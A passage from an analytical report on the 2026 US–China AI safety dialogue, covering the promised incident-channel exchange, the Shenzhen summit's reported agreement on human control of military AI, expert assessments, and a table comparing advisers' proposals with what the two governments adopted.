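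Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, told Yuyuan Tantian that federal cooperation might be slow but that California could go first and build trust and institutions for others to copy. California already requires frontier developers to report some incidents to the state, so its officials would have something to discuss. However, they couldn't speak for the federal government in an emergency, and the White House might well object to their involvement.

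### Whether the exchange took place

Around 10 November, Bessent told the National Committee on US–China Relations that "we have begun that important work by establishing a new dialogue", according to Sputnik. He described the incident channel as one the two countries were still establishing. A week later, the governments had announced no separate date for the exchange. On 24 November, Abiri's Caixin article *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the exchange as set for that month.

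At the start of December there was still no public sign that the promised exchange had happened. If officials did meet, neither government appears to have said who attended or what they decided. The two governments could also count the presidents' conversation in Shenzhen on 19 November as the exchange, but the presidents had many other subjects to cover, so it would be a poor substitute for a meeting of specialists.

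A delay wouldn't prove that the dialogue had failed, since the first talks also started later than expected. Bessent said in May that they could begin within four to eight weeks, and they began after about four months. But November was the only date in either text. If it passed without a meeting, the situation would be much like the one after Geneva, when the governments had held one round of talks and no second.

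### The Shenzhen meeting

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen during the Asia-Pacific summit. *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Xi called for the two countries to address AI security risks together and keep the technology under human control, while Trump opposed global rules that he said could constrain AI. In her December column, *The AI arms race has a new front*, Thorbecke reports that Trump said he and Xi agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and that China stated in its account that AI should stay "always under human control".

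These statements don't conflict, because Trump can oppose worldwide regulation and still want an arrangement between two countries. But nobody could tell from "guardrails" or "human control" whether a particular company had to do anything differently.

On 20 November, Bessent told CNBC about a more specific agreement between the presidents that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Press reports of the agreement are based on his remarks. More than a week after the summit, neither side had explained how the agreement would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

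Taken literally, the agreement would be far broader than the one Biden and Xi reached in 2024, which covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Bessent spoke of "any military decisions", as quoted in The News International's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans* (2026). That wording would cover defensive systems that must react to an incoming missile or a cyberattack within seconds. Neither military is likely to give up these systems, but the agreement may not require it, because an officer who switches one on in the morning is arguably "involved" in everything it does that day.

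McGuire had called nuclear weapons "likely a class of one" for agreements of this kind. He would be wrong if both governments confirmed the agreement Bessent described and named the weapons it covers. Until they do, Bessent's account is better evidence that both leaders like the principle than that either has accepted a limit.

Washington also tightened its restrictions on exporting advanced AI chips to China just before the Shenzhen meeting, according to BigGo Finance. Critics had feared that the talks would delay such measures, but in this case they didn't, and Xi still met Trump. One episode is not conclusive, because the missing November exchange might turn out to be partly a result of the tighter restrictions.

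### Verdicts from the two countries

Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, was fairly positive about the September summit. He saw its working-level contacts and crisis-management arrangements as an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized", as quoted in ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), but the article found no major breakthroughs. Wang was judging the whole summit, including a planned memorandum on preventing crises between the two militaries, and his description fits that memorandum better than the AI channel.

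Y. Tony Yang (2026) is much more critical in *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile*, writing that, by several accounts, the channel is for now only an open line between Bessent and He Lifeng, with no standing body of technical people behind it. If those accounts are right, the AI part of the summit is still the personal diplomacy that Wang hoped the two countries were moving beyond.

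Yang also thinks people are judging the summit by the wrong precedent, the nuclear hotline between Washington and Moscow. That hotline suited nuclear weapons because a handful of states own them, keep them in known places and control them through a chain of command. AI spreads much more freely. On OpenRouter, a marketplace through which developers reach many companies' models, Chinese models went from a small minority of traffic in February to a majority in September. A criminal in a third country could use one of them to attack a fourth, and Beijing and Washington might never discuss it over a hotline. Yang would have preferred an early-warning system like those for disease.

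A hotline misses most AI risks, but its purpose is to stop two nuclear powers from misreading an accident as an attack, which is a problem for those two governments to solve. Disease surveillance has a weakness as a model because it also depends on governments admitting bad news early, which China was slow to do when SARS broke out in 2002.

At a Brookings event on 6 October, three American specialists set modest standards. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reports that Kyle Chan valued the official dialogue mainly because it gave Chinese participants a "green light from the top". Sheehan thought the best near-term result might be something "short of cooperation" but better than unrestrained competition. He suggested technical exchanges on how to build sandboxes (sealed-off environments for testing models) that models cannot escape. James Andrew Lewis of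 the Center for European Policy Analysis, who has negotiated with China, said arms control was not a suitable framework because the two countries see the risks differently and lack the data that such negotiations need.

The same article cites Bloomberg Intelligence's estimate that the best Chinese models trailed their American rivals by about 3 percent on benchmark scores, down from 15 percent earlier in the year. Kimmel doubted that Beijing would accept limits while its AI was weaker, but that obstacle may shrink if China soon considers itself an equal. A small gap in test scores doesn't necessarily mean a small gap in computing power or in unreleased models, so Chinese leaders may not feel equal yet.

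### The recommendations and their fate

The table compares the main recommendations with what the governments had made public by early December. "Adopted" means the outcome matches the recommendation, whatever the reason.

| Proposal | Recommendation | Result | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimmel | A working group on one or two manageable subjects, such as chemical and biological threats | Not adopted | Neither text on AI mentions a working group or a specific risk |
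| Kimmel | A shared statement that catastrophic AI risks need bilateral talks | Not adopted | Both texts mention only "risks and benefits" |
| Bishop | A permanent Strategic AI Dialogue | Partly adopted | A named dialogue exists, with one further date but no schedule or named officials |
| Khalid | Rules of conduct for states and AI vendors | Not adopted | Neither text lists protected infrastructure or duties for vendors |
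| Khalid | Talks in which distillation doesn't set the tone | Cannot be told | Neither text mentions distillation, but the discussions were private |
| Thorbecke | Enough visibility to reduce suspicion | Cannot be told | The dialogue could provide it, but neither side has published what it learned |
| Thorbecke | No package deal with tariffs or chips | Adopted, as far as is publicly known | Neither text ties AI safety to a concession |
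| CAP | An "AI red phone" | Partly adopted | The governments agreed to set up a channel, and Bessent still called it unfinished in November |
| CAP | A joint definition of a security threat | Not adopted | Yuyuan Tantian listed a similar task for November |
| CAP | A working group on pacing, a joint call to publish safety research, and a presidential statement on loss of control | Not adopted | Neither text contains them, and Trump resisted curbs |
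| Godek and Elmgren | A standing dialogue with shared definitions, information exchange, incident notification and joint reviews | Partly adopted | The texts cover information exchange and notification in outline, but not definitions or reviews |

The governments' actions fully match only one proposal, which was to avoid a bargain. Even this match is uncertain, because they held the first AI dialogue within the trade talks and could have made the bargain privately there.

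Bishop's proposal is hard to judge because "dialogue" can mean an institution or a conversation. Neither text sets up a permanent dialogue, since neither names officials or fixes a schedule. Some news reports called the dialogue "regular", but neither official passage uses that word. Sheehan evidently didn't think the matter was settled, since he told the Brookings audience that a good result for November would be to "turn this into a structured ongoing dialogue". Chan considered that feasible. Still, the Geneva talks produced neither a name nor a date for a second round, so September was a step towards permanence. The best sign of a further step would be a date for a third exchange.

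The incident channel adds little if it only connects Bessent and He, who were already negotiating about trade and could presumably have reached each other in a crisis. It would offer something new if duty officers on both sides could use it without waiting for their superiors, but no public evidence shows that they can.

The governments came close to making the shared statement Kimmel proposed. Both said, in nearly the same words, that AI carries risks they should discuss together. But Kimmel wanted them to name catastrophe, and a government worried only about unemployment could have signed what they wrote. The omission is significant because this was the least demanding of all the recommendations. The drafters may have thought a word like "catastrophic" would alarm people or clash with "benefits", or perhaps nobody suggested it.

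The reported Shenzhen agreement resembles the rules of conduct Khalid wanted in that it concerns how states behave and requires neither to give up models or chips. But Khalid's rules were meant to let each side know in advance what the other would treat as forbidden. An agreement known only from one official's brief description can't do that, and neither government could show that the other had broken it.

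Evidence that Thorbecke's main aim was being met would have to come from how officials talk and make decisions over the following year. An American official arguing against rushing a model because China was testing its own carefully would be such evidence. The title of her December column doesn't suggest that she thought the race had calmed.

### Whether the proposals had any influence

The two presidents agreed on the dialogue in May, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), so the September proposals can't have prompted it. Fudan University's analysts cite a Wall Street Journal report from before that summit that Washington and Beijing were weighing an official AI dialogue led by Bessent. Bishop, Godek and Elmgren were advising on what form the dialogue should take after the governments had already agreed to hold it.

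The channel is a better candidate for CAP's influence, since Bessent proposed it on 20 September, shortly after CAP recommended a red phone. But the timing is very weak evidence, because the idea had many other possible sources. Ruhl proposed such a hotline in 2024. In May, Xiao Qian recommended ways to communicate about incidents, and Elmgren and Koh sketched a design soon after that month's summit. The July breach at Hugging Face also gave any official who followed the news a reason to think of such a channel.

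Advisers also tend to recommend what they expect governments to do, so a match in the table above may reflect a good forecast rather than influential advice. By early September, for example, Reuters had reported that American officials wanted laboratories in both countries to share information to prevent AI-directed attacks. Anyone who proposed an incident channel after that was partly making a forecast.

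Adoption of a detail distinctive to one proposal, such as Elmgren and Koh's three tiers of incidents or Kimmel's suggestion to open the talks to public comment, would be stronger evidence of influence. The published texts contain no such detail, only ideas that many people had already had.

Ideas could still have reached the governments through private conversations. Craig Mundie was sounding out Chinese counterparts on American ideas before the summit, and Yuyuan Tantian consulted central participants in the Track 2 talks before it published its list for November. That list closely resembles the unofficial advice, including Sun Chenghao's tiers of risk and the reporting deadlines. The resemblance does not prove influence, because people who think seriously about an incident line will arrive at many of the same questions independently. But it does make the unofficial dialogues a more likely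 route for ideas than articles published in the weeks before the meeting.
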